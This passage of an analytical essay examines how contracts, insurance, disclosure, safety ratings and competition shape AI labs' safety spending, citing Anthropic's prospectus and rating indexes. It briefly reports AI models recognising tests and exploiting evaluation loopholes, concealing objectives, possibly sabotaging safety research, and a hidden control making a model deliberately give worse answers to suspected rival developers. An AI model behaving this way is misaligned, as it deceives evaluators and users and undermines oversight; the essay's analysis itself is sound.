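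Fried and Reiter conclude that powerful guardians can harm both investors and their own cause. They see the same pattern in OpenAI's 2023 board crisis. Two cases are a small sample, and a guardian who blocks a dangerous model might achieve a lot before being removed. Still, a safety veto may not last if it costs investors so much that they look for a way around it.

### How do computing contracts make delay expensive?

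Suppose a lab expects revenue of 100 and computing costs of 60, and a safety delay would reduce both its computing use and its revenue by a fifth. If the lab pays only for the computing power it uses, it loses 20 in revenue and saves 12, so the delay costs 8. If it has promised to pay the full 60 regardless of use, the delay costs 20. The fixed commitment makes the delay two and a half times as expensive, even though the risk that justifies it is the same.

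Anthropic has signed several contracts of the second kind. It told investors in a draft prospectus, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026). Its agreement with Amazon has similar terms. A $31.4 billion commitment to Microsoft "is non-cancelable except in the event of Microsoft's uncured material breach". Such contracts are easy for the supplier to enforce because they fix the amount and the payment period. Both parties must agree to any amendment, and Anthropic's customers have no say.

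News reports give very different totals for these commitments because they count different things at different dates.

| Total | Source and date in 2026 | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | Confidential draft, reported in September | Deals with six partners, some of them cancellable |
| $542–567 billion | Fortune's count from the public prospectus, October | $417 billion of agreements and $125–150 billion of reserved capacity |
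| Up to $807 billion | MarketWatch's estimate, October | Firm commitments and possible further spending |
| $895.4 billion | Amended prospectus, November | Commitments through 2045 |

Reuters's figures for each partner add up to about $518 billion, which explains the lowest total. Anthropic owed about $414 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft and for equipment leases related to the chip company Broadcom. It could also spend up to $84.5 billion with Elon Musk's xAI, most of it cancellable with 90 days' notice, and expected to spend more than $20 billion with the chipmaker AMD. The $414 billion is the 80% that Anthropic described as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

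Fortune's range for October seems to leave out some large deals. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026), which relays Fortune's figures, separately mentions up to $120.5 billion for computing from SpaceX and $125.2 billion in lease payments for data centres that partners will run for Anthropic. Adding both to Fortune's range gives $788–813 billion, although the categories may overlap. That total is close to MarketWatch's estimate and to the roughly $800 billion that Tom's Hardware and Mowshowitz each give.

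Anthropic did not publish a total for its commitments in October. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) notes that the company had redacted the amount, and warns against treating MarketWatch's estimate as a measure of fixed liabilities. The $895.4 billion in the amended prospectus is the best total as of November, but it is a poor guide to immediate pressure because the payments run for almost two decades.

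The amount due within 12 months, $69.8 billion, matters more for a decision to delay a model. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level for a year, it would total about $68 billion. The company could cover a shortfall from its cash for some time, so it isn't forced to release a model next month. But selling less wouldn't reduce most of the bill, and the company also has to pay staff and other costs.

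One financing agreement directly penalises low revenue. Anthropic may issue Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares, to cover lease payments. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), the interest rate is 9% but rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. On the full $42 billion, the increase would add almost $1.7 billion a year in interest. Broadcom could then also convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, reducing existing shareholders' stake in the company. The reported terms make no exception for revenue lost by delaying a model for safety.

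Suppliers' investments in Anthropic reinforce this. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC took part in the $26 billion private share sale alongside the listing, according to The Tech Portal. If Anthropic grows, they can gain from both the chips or services it uses and the shares they own. They could also lose from a serious accident, so they might still support some safety spending.

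Fixed contracts can also make safety research cheaper. If Anthropic delayed a release and had idle chips, it could run more safety tests on them at little extra cost. This benefit is small as long as customers want all of Anthropic's computing power. Tom's Hardware reports that demand has consistently exceeded the company's supply, so Anthropic could usually sell the computing time it spends on safety tests.

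### What do customer contracts require?

Standard contracts for business customers protect the customer's data and limit each side's liability. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms, for instance, state that "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services." A customer can enforce that promise in court, and anyone can read it on the company's website.

The same terms include an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's legal costs and damages. Anthropic agrees to defend paying customers against claims that their use of its services infringes someone's copyright or patent. It makes no such general promise about harm from a dangerous answer or an AI agent that deletes a company's records. The terms limit each side's liability for most other losses to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. A customer who pays $2 million a year and loses $30 million because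 of a faulty model could recover at most $2 million under this cap. The lab would bear less than 7% of the loss, so a programme that prevented such losses would save it little.

Usage limits do more to protect people outside the contract. Anthropic's usage policy forbids customers from using Claude to develop biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the company can suspend an account that breaks the rules. But the people these rules protect aren't parties to the contract and generally can't enforce it. Anthropic can also amend the policy and allows itself to adjust some restrictions for selected government customers.

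Customers would need audit rights to check whether a lab had spent money on safety. European law already requires some of these rights. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company that processes personal data for a customer must allow audits and report data breaches to the customer without undue delay. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, goes further for banks and other financial firms. Their contracts with technology suppliers that support a critical function must grant "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit".

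A bank that uses an AI model for a critical function can use these rights to examine security and plans for outages. The rights are less useful for examining risks to other people, such as whether the model could assist a terrorist. Breach notices have a similar gap. A customer may learn quickly that an outsider has seen its data, but may never learn that a model tried to deceive its testers unless the lab has agreed to report that too.

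Large customers can negotiate stronger terms, but these contracts are usually private. A bank might get a lab to promise that it will run a specified safety test before each release. Other customers would benefit from the test without knowing about it, so they would not ask other labs to run it. A published standard clause would do more to change expectations, because investors could see how much demand there was for it.

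### What do governments put in their contracts?

Public buyers can publish standard terms and apply them to many purchases. Model clauses for buying AI in Europe, updated in March 2025 with the European Commission's support, include a version for high-risk systems that requires suppliers to manage risks, keep records and accept audits. The clauses are voluntary, so public buyers can leave them out.

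A US executive order of July 2025 told agencies to buy only language models that met its standards for truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Contracts must require the vendor to pay for removing a model if the agency cancels because the vendor broke those rules. A government could apply the same penalty to a lab that skipped agreed safety tests.

In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for many US agencies, proposed a clause that would give the government a licence to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose". The clause would also bar systems from refusing work because of their supplier's discretionary policies. A lab could still pay for accuracy and security under such a clause, but it would have to give up some usage limits to keep federal customers.

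Such terms can change quickly. OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's negotiations with the department collapsed. The wording published in February 2026 allowed use "for all lawful purposes". After public criticism, the parties added that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". OpenAI also said it would keep control of its technical safeguards and run the models on its own cloud service.

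That technical control may protect safety spending better than the contract's wording does. OpenAI can change or maintain a safeguard it runs itself without asking a judge to interpret "intentionally". But OpenAI has published only extracts from the contract, so outsiders can't tell what else the department may demand, or what happens if the two sides disagree about a safeguard.

### Could insurance put a price on safety?

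An insurer can charge a lab less if the lab reduces its risk of an accident. Suppose a lab buys insurance against an accident that would cost $1 billion and has a 2% chance of happening each year. The insurer must charge at least $20 million a year to cover its expected losses. If a safety programme halves the risk, the expected loss falls by $10 million a year, and the insurer can reduce the price by about that much.

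Such a discount makes safety spending depend less on what customers do. If the programme in the worked example also reduced the insurance bill by 4, the investor would gain 20x − 6, and the programme would break even if 30% of customers asked, rather than 50%. A discount of more than 10 would make the programme worthwhile even if nobody asked. But if the insurer charged careful and careless labs the same price, insurance would weaken their incentive to spend on safety, because the insurer would pay for their accidents.

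Insurers have been limiting what they cover. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had sought permission from US regulators to offer policies that exclude liabilities linked to AI. Berkley's proposed wording covered "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

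Insurers set prices from past losses, and there have been few large AI accidents. Correlated losses are a bigger problem. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $10 million claim. If the accidents are independent, it expects about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20, so $200 million is nearly always enough. If every customer uses the same AI model and any fault would affect them all, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing that year and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. The average loss is $100 million a year in both cases, but a $10 billion loss could bankrupt the insurer.

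Labs therefore struggle to buy enough insurance. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only a small part of the damages from a major accident. A specialist market is developing for smaller risks. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began arranging policies through Lloyd's of London that can pay out when a customer's chatbot performs much worse than expected.

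A specialist insurer has to test a model before setting a price, so it may know more about the model's reliability than the customer does. That makes insurance most useful for frequent, moderate faults. A catastrophe could exceed any insurer's funds. A lab also needs no insurance against harm that no court would make it pay for, so it gets no discount on its premiums for preventing that harm.

### Can owners commit by choosing the right manager?

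*Strategic Corporate Social Responsibility Activities and Corporate Governance in Imperfectly Competitive Markets* (Manasakis, Mitrokostas and Petrakis, 2012) models a way to promise responsible conduct without writing every detail into a contract. In the model, two competing firms can spend money on matters such as working conditions or pollution. Customers would pay more for this but can't observe it, even after using the product. Economists call a product with such hidden qualities a credence good. Customers can't observe much of an AI lab's safety work either.

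In a simplified version with invented figures, customers pay 4s more for each unit if they expect the firm to make a responsible effort s, which adds 10s² to the unit's cost. If s is 0.2, customers would pay 0.8 more and the cost would rise by 0.4, so the firm would gain 0.4. But once customers expect 0.2, the firm can spend nothing and keep the whole 0.8. Customers foresee this and refuse to pay extra, so the firm makes no effort and both sides lose.

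The owners can solve the problem by hiring a manager known to care about responsible conduct and letting her decide. If she personally values the effort at 4s per unit, she will choose 0.2 even when nobody can check, because that level gives her the greatest benefit after costs. Customers know her record, expect the effort and pay the extra 0.8. The owners gain 0.4 per unit, even though they care only about profit.

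Manasakis and colleagues find that firms whose managers care about social responsibility sell more, charge higher prices and earn more than firms that make no effort. When customers care more about responsibility, owners hire managers who care less, because each unit of effort already brings in more money. Hiring committed managers raises profits when there are only a few firms, but in a highly competitive industry the costs outweigh the extra revenue. Only a few labs build the most capable AI models, which fits the case where profits rise, but those labs could still compete fiercely.

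If the model applies to AI, an investor who cares only about money might welcome a chief executive with a long record of concern about safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has such a record. He and the other founders left OpenAI in 2020, and Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026 after finding that it could discover and exploit unknown software flaws. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the founders and the Trust helped them delay Mythos's wider release. He added that they felt they were leading the field at the time, so the episode is weak evidence of what they would do if they were behind.

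The model also assumes that the manager's attitude doesn't change and that she will suffer for deceiving customers. A chief executive's priorities can shift as a company grows or rivals catch up. Anthropic's investors did not choose Amodei and can't replace him, so they have to judge whether he and the other founders will keep their present views.

### How easily can founders withdraw a promise?

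Founders can revoke most voluntary safety pledges. Amodei's listing-day safety promise carries no penalty, and customers can't sue for damages if the company doesn't delay a release. Anthropic can amend its Responsible Scaling Policy, and has done so several times. Reuters reports that the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. This may reduce their personal interest in a high share price, but it doesn't oblige the company to spend anything on safety.

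Breaking a promise can still hurt a company. Employees might resign, and customers might stop believing the company, which would remove any premium it earned for safety. That threat is strongest when people can see the breach, so it does little to stop a company from quietly cutting a safety budget it has never published.

Some flexibility is also useful. A lab that permanently promised to spend a fixed sum on one testing method would have to keep paying for it even after researchers found a better one. Investors might refuse to fund a company whose guardians could impose any cost on them, which is why Fried preferred a trust that investors could remove.

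A notice period would preserve much of that flexibility. A lab could promise to maintain a published safety programme and to give a year's public notice before ending it, with a penalty for stopping early. A customer who signed a one-year contract could then rely on the programme for the whole contract, even if the founders changed their minds the next day. Investors would know the longest period they might have to fund it. The lab could give its customers or an independent body the right to enforce the promise, so that the founders could not waive it themselves.

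Legislation would remove more of the founders' discretion. Fan and Nguyen, two law professors who compared the governance of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, propose that corporate law require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. Anthropic already has a safety and risk committee, whose members are the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, according to Reuters. A legal requirement would stop a later board from abolishing it. The committee could still approve a small safety budget unless the law also gave it money to spend or the power to delay a release.

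## Does disclosure let outsiders reward safer labs?

Investors and customers can reward a safer lab only if they can tell which lab is safer. Labs already publish a good deal about safety, and outside groups grade them on it. This information helps only if outsiders can understand and check it, and it helps more if they know that others have read it too.

### Why might a lab reveal its own weaknesses?

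The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that sellers may reveal the quality of their products even if no law requires it. They assumed that a seller knows how good its product is, that it can stay silent but can't lie, and that buyers can check any claim at no cost.

Suppose three labs have safety quality of 9, 6 and 3. Customers know these three levels but not which lab has which, and they pay each lab a price equal to the quality they expect from it. If no lab discloses its quality, customers pay each one 6, the average. The best lab can get 9 by proving its quality, so it does. Customers now know that the other two labs average 4.5, so the middle lab proves its quality and gets 6. That leaves only the worst lab, which gets 3 whether or not it discloses.

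If this argument applied fully to AI, customers and investors would take a lab's silence about its safety budget as bad news, and every lab but the worst would publish its budget. No lab appears to do so, so at least one of the argument's assumptions must be false.

### When does disclosure fail?

Proving quality usually costs money. Suppose customers would pay three labs 9, 6 and 3 if they knew each lab's quality, and a lab can prove its quality only by buying an audit for 2. The best lab buys the audit because it keeps 7. The middle lab would keep 4, so its choice depends on what customers assume about labs without an audit. If customers pay unaudited labs 4.5, the middle lab skips the audit, and customers are right because the two unaudited labs are worth 4.5 on average. If customers assume that any unaudited lab is the worst and pay 3, the middle lab buys the audit, and customers are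 right because only the worst lab remains unaudited.

| Cost of an audit | What customers pay a silent lab | Labs that disclose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | Best and middle |
| 2 | 3 | Best and middle |
| 2 | 4.5 | Best only |
| 5 | 6 | None |

When an audit costs 2, there are two equilibria, and which one occurs depends only on what customers expect. If customers were more suspicious, labs would disclose more, even with no change in the law or the price of audits.

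Customers must also understand the claim. Suppose half of them can't interpret an audit and go on paying 6. If no other lab discloses, the best lab would receive 7.5 on average by disclosing and keep 5.5 after paying for the audit. It earns 6 by staying silent, so it doesn't disclose. Experiments suggest that people also infer too little from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin found that participants guessed too high when others withheld a number, which made it profitable to withhold low numbers.

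AI safety is partly a credence good, so customers may be unable to judge it even after years of use. If nobody can check claims about it, the worst lab can claim a quality of 9 as easily as the best lab. Customers then have no reason to believe either lab, so they pay both 6.

Labs may not know how safe their own models are. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Anthropic has told investors that its models have become better at concealing their objectives and that its ability to measure their alignment (how well they follow their developers' intentions) "may decline as a result", according to Nolan. A lab can also avoid a poor result by not running a test, and outsiders can't tell whether a lab that publishes no result is hiding a poor one or doesn't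 have one.

### Public information also shows what others know

An investor who reads a lab's published safety report learns about the lab and also learns what customers know about it. Knowing what customers know matters when the investor's profit depends on their demand for safety.

In the earlier worked example, an investor gains 20x − 10 from funding a safety programme, where x is the share of customers who ask for it. Suppose an auditor sends customers a report privately, and it persuades 70% of them to ask. If the investor believes it persuaded only 30%, he expects 20 × 0.3 − 10 = −4 and refuses to pay, though he would have gained 4. If the auditor had published the report and the investor could see that customers were reading it, he would have funded the programme.

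Investors and customers are equally unsure about each other, so a well-known rating could influence both groups more than a better report that each member reads alone. A technical document on a lab's website is public, but it does little to change expectations if each reader assumes that few others have read it.

Publicity can also spread mistakes. Morris and Shin showed in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002) that people who want to match what others do may rely too heavily on a public signal. If a well-known rating overstated a lab's safety, investors might rely on it because they expected customers to.

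### How much does Anthropic's prospectus reveal?

CBS News counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page prospectus, or about 28%. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list many risks. Anthropic's list is unusual because it includes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Nolan reports that Anthropic acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern.

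Some of the warnings describe how safety work itself could fail. Claude does a growing share of Anthropic's coding and research, including safety research. If it misbehaved, it could undermine that work or introduce faults into later models. The company also acknowledged that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them properly. Investors can learn from these warnings that Anthropic's current safety methods may not be enough, but not how much the company spends on better ones.

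Liability makes statements in a prospectus more credible than statements in a speech. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the prospectus contained an important false statement or was misleading because it left out a fact, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The State of AI, a news site, contrasts this with Anthropic's earlier public warnings, which had few downsides for the company and helped its brand. But Anthropic had to print on the cover that the Securities and Exchange Commission had not passed judgment on the prospectus's accuracy or adequacy.

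Companies can be held liable for warning investors too little about risks, but hardly ever for warning them too much. A careful lab and a careless one would both have their lawyers list every serious danger, so investors can learn little from the list about which lab is more careful.

Warning of a risk also doesn't commit a company to reducing it. Anthropic could halve its spending on monitoring next year without contradicting its statements that its models might cause a catastrophe. Those warnings might even help its defence if investors sued after an accident.

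The law limits how vague a company can be about events that have already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue a claim against Alphabet because the company had described security failures as a possibility after discovering one in its Google+ social network. A lab that has suffered a serious incident therefore takes a legal risk if it tells investors only that incidents "could" occur.

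Later filings may be more informative. As a listed company, Anthropic must report important changes to its risk factors, so investors can compare versions. If it replaced a general warning about monitoring with a statement that monitoring had failed in a particular product, investors would learn of an actual failure, which they can't do from 93 pages of possible dangers.

Investors also need to connect a warning to profits. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes treats the danger of models going rogue as an operational risk that grows as the models gain autonomy and access to real systems. He lists legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments and damage to business customers' trust, each of which an investor can roughly price.

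### What do the safety ratings measure?

The best-known outside rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and preparation for existential dangers. Seven experts reviewed public documents and companies' survey answers available up to 3 June. Each expert graded the areas closest to their own field and decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades.

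| Company | Summer 2025 score | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.62 | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | D | F | 0.47 |
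| Mistral | Not rated | Not rated | F | 0.33 |

The scores use the American grade scale, on which an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. Letter grades can exaggerate small differences. OpenAI's 2.28 was 0.02 short of a C+, and one passage of the institute's report gives it that grade. The number of indicators rose from 33 to 37 between the summer 2025 and summer 2026 editions, so Anthropic's rise of 0.02 means almost nothing. xAI's fall of 0.58 is harder to dismiss, although for the first time the company did not return the survey, and taking part is one of the indicators.

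Mistral, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek didn't answer the survey either. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral told the news agency AFP the index didn't suit its approach of publishing models that anyone can download and modify. Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning implies that a silent company probably has something to hide. But a small company might consider the survey a waste of time, or expect that customers won't care. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor safety practice and can't verify companies' claims.

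SaferAI, a French nonprofit, grades frontier safety policies instead of companies as a whole. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applies SaferAI's method to 12 companies' policies, using 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 51%, so most could improve a lot using existing practices.

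Scores were especially low for independent oversight. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic documented a position similar to an executive risk officer. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened some commitments without explaining why, and that many used phrases such as "may consider", which let them decide later. A customer who read such a policy couldn't predict what the company would do in a crisis, or tell afterwards whether it had broken a promise.

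Anthropic stayed near the top of SaferAI's ratings, but its scores fell. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a June 2026 essay, SaferAI cut Anthropic's rating from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. The first cut came after Anthropic replaced some measurable limits in its policy with less precise ones. These ratings use a different scale, so they can't be compared with the 34%.

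SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both rank Anthropic first, but their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent rankings would be, because both rely heavily on what companies publish and the institute drew on SaferAI's indicators and evidence when it assessed safety policies. Both might also rate a lab that writes well about safety above one that does more for safety but publishes less.

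A newer kind of rating tests models' behaviour. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports large differences in how leading models act when they work as autonomous agents. Models that anyone can download did worst. A lab can't improve such a score by rewriting a policy, although a model might behave better in a test than in ordinary use.

### Has anyone acted on a rating?

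Good evidence that any investor or customer has used disclosures to reward a safer lab is hard to find. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that investors and customers ignored SaferAI's downgrades of Anthropic. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026. Between those dates, SaferAI lowered Anthropic's rating twice, and in February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell behind.

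The rise in value shows that the downgrades didn't stop investors from buying, but rapid sales growth could have hidden a smaller effect on the price. Some investors may also have compared Anthropic with its rivals, most of which scored worse.

The essay concludes that the market rewards only visible safety, such as Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms. Restraint in training new models, by contrast, has no obvious buyer. This distinction is plausible, but Anthropic's value rose for many reasons at once, so the increase doesn't prove that investors rewarded the refusal.

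Anthropic's release of Fable 5 in June 2026 is better evidence that disclosure can change a lab's conduct. The model's 319-page system card, which describes its tests and safeguards, mentioned a hidden control. If the model detected signs that someone was using it to develop a rival's advanced AI, it would deliberately give them worse answers. Researchers found the passage within hours. About a day later, after sharp criticism, Anthropic apologised and made the control visible to users, but kept the restriction.

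This worked because the control was easy to understand and affected users directly. A cut in long-term safety research would be harder to notice. The episode may also discourage frankness, since a lab could avoid such criticism by leaving awkward details out of its system card.

Ratings may instead influence companies through potential employees and regulators. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. The Future of Life Institute says it wants to put pressure on companies' reputations. Meta's grade on the institute's index rose from D to D+ as the company published a more detailed safety policy, but legal deadlines were approaching, so the index may not have influenced the policy.

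Large customers could make safety ratings matter more to labs by writing them into purchasing rules. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* suggests using the index to judge how well a supplier governs itself, because the grades don't certify that any particular model is safe. A bank, for example, might require any supplier graded below C to explain its grade. If the bank published this rule, investors would also learn that a poor grade could reduce a lab's sales.

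### What must labs publish by law?

The laws reduce labs' freedom to stay silent, but they send some of the most useful information only to officials.

| Law | What labs must publish | What they must tell officials | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety policy, and a report with each new frontier model | Serious safety incidents, and summaries of risks from models used internally | 1 January 2026 |
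| New York's RAISE Act | A safety policy | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | A summary of the data used to train each model | How the lab assesses and reduces serious risks, and any serious incidents | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

The Future of Life Institute also lists Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws that were in force or due to take effect when its reviewers graded the companies.

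The main requirements of California's law apply to developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million. A company must say in its policy how it uses outside assessors, but the law doesn't require an independent audit. The company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its policy, though Stelling and colleagues note that it isn't yet clear exactly what would count as a violation. Anthropic's revenue was about $7.7 million an hour in the third quarter of 2026, so the maximum fine for one violation equals roughly eight minutes of its sales. A breach could still cost it far more if customers or staff left.

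A fine for breaking one's own policy also gives companies a reason to promise less. A promise to "consider appropriate measures" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to stop training when a model passes a stated test. Outside ratings may partly counter this incentive, since SaferAI gives lower scores for vague wording that the law allows.

European fines are much larger, at up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion. Labs can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Labs that sign send their safety policies and reports on their riskiest models to the EU's AI Office. Under the code, outside experts should also evaluate these models, with some exceptions, such as when a lab can't find a qualified evaluator.

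Labs have to publish only summaries of these documents, and only where that helps reduce risk. Officials may therefore learn a lot about a lab while investors and customers learn little about it or about each other. Publishing the full documents could expose trade secrets or help attackers. An authority could avoid both problems and still inform the market by publishing a simple finding, such as whether each lab ran the tests it promised.

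### What could embedded evaluators add?

Most outside testers see a finished model for a short time, and the lab decides what else to show them. An embedded evaluator has continuing access inside the company and could see tests the lab chose not to publish, watch how staff use unreleased models, and check whether safety researchers received the computing power managers had promised them.

Giving an outside evaluator continuing access to a lab would help with several weaknesses in the argument that disclosure lets outsiders reward safer labs. The evaluator could check the lab on behalf of thousands of customers, sparing them from repeating the work. It could explain technical results in terms buyers understand. It could also report that the lab had skipped an important test, so outsiders would not have to guess why the lab was silent. But the evaluator might be no better than the lab's own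 staff at catching a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

How much outsiders could learn from an evaluator would depend largely on its contract. If the lab pays the evaluator, can dismiss it and can block its reports, outsiders couldn't tell whether silence meant that all was well or that the lab had suppressed bad news. For this reason, the Future of Life Institute's latest survey asked companies about their financial and other ties to outside evaluators. A fixed publication date would make suppression easier to spot, because a missing report would be a warning. The lab could remove details that would help attackers, but it would have to say that it had done so.

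In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators as part of his proposal to slow AI development, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. It is unclear how far either company had carried out its promise by early December. Outsiders could judge progress if the labs named their evaluators, described what those evaluators can see, and let them publish a first report without company approval.

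Anthropic had already given outsiders a smaller role than an embedded evaluator would have. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. This makes it harder for managers to pick a friendly reviewer. However, the reviewers judge what the company has written about its risks, while an embedded evaluator could see the work as it happens.

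### Do ratings draw effort away from what they miss?

A lab that wants a better grade may neglect whatever the raters can't see. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom made the general argument in 1991 that if an employer rewards only the part of a job that is easy to measure, workers put less effort into the rest.

Suppose a lab has ten safety researchers. Five run tests whose results the lab publishes, and five watch for misuse of unreleased models. If n people produce a benefit of √n in either job, the total benefit is √5 + √5, or about 4.47. A rating that counts only published tests might lead the lab to move three people from monitoring to testing. The lab's rating would rise, but the total benefit would fall to √8 + √2, or about 4.24.

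Under current ratings, a lab could improve its score without becoming safer. The Future of Life Institute can't assess how much companies invest in protecting their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose it, and it concedes that it may undervalue safety culture. Stelling and colleagues look for commitments in a document but don't measure how well the company carries them out, so a lab could raise its score with a few weeks of careful drafting.

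Public ratings can lead the people being rated to avoid hard cases. Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite studied the report cards that New York and Pennsylvania introduced for heart surgery in the early 1990s. Surgeons and hospitals responded partly by avoiding patients who were more likely to die, and sicker patients had worse results. An AI lab might similarly avoid publishing a hard test that its model could fail.

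Ratings can also increase the total amount of safety work. If the lab in the example hired three more testers and left the monitoring team alone, the benefit would rise to √8 + √5, or about 5.06. And if managers were already neglecting the unmeasured work, ratings would draw little effort away from it. Jin and Leslie found that when Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998, inspection scores rose and customers paid more attention to hygiene. They also found that fewer people fell ill, but later researchers have disputed this.

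Raters can reduce the problem by changing what they measure. The Future of Life Institute added indicators for serious incidents and military use in 2026. An embedded evaluator with access to all of a lab's unpublished activities could pick a few at random each quarter and report how well the lab had done them. Because the lab wouldn't know which ones the evaluator would pick, it would have a reason to do all of them well.

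## Does competition between labs lower safety spending?

A lab that delays a model to make it safer bears the whole cost of the delay but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose three labs are equally advanced (the figures here are invented). A month of extra testing costs a lab 6 in postponed profits and lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. A catastrophe would cost each lab 400, so one lab's delay saves each lab an average of 4, or 12 in total. The lab that delays gives up 6 to save itself 4, and also loses sales worth 5 to its rivals.

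If all three waited, each would pay 6 and save 12, and none would lose sales to the others. But each lab does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, so none will wait without a binding rule. None of the labs counts the harm a catastrophe would do to the public.

Some direct evidence suggests that competition shortens testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days, and the newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Shorter tests can be just as good, so the cut doesn't necessarily mean less safety.

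### Why would labs race towards something they expect to lose from?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a University of Chicago working paper, models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a firm more likely to finish first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. In the model, firms put more of their resources into speed when there are more competitors.

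A much simpler model than theirs, with invented figures, reproduces the main results. Each of N labs has resources R and puts a share x of them into speed. If a lab that chose x wins, the chance of a catastrophe is also x. Safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, but a catastrophe costs every lab 100. Lab i's expected payoff is

U_i = 100R × [x_i(1 − x_i) − Σx_j²] ÷ (r + RΣx_j)

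The sums cover all the labs. The first term in the brackets comes from the prize, and the second from catastrophes, whichever lab causes them. Dividing by r + RΣx_j allows for the wait, since labs discount later gains and losses at the rate r. When every lab chooses the same x, each expects to gain 100(1 − x)/N − 100x at the moment AGI arrives. The table sets r at 1. (The equilibrium x solves (3N − 1)x² + (4r/R + 1 − N)x − r/R = 0.)

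| Number of labs | Risk of catastrophe if R = 1 | Risk of catastrophe if R = 2 | Each lab's expected gain when AGI arrives, if R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.9% | 23.2% | 14.2 |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0 |
| 4 | 25.9% | 26.3% | −7.4 |

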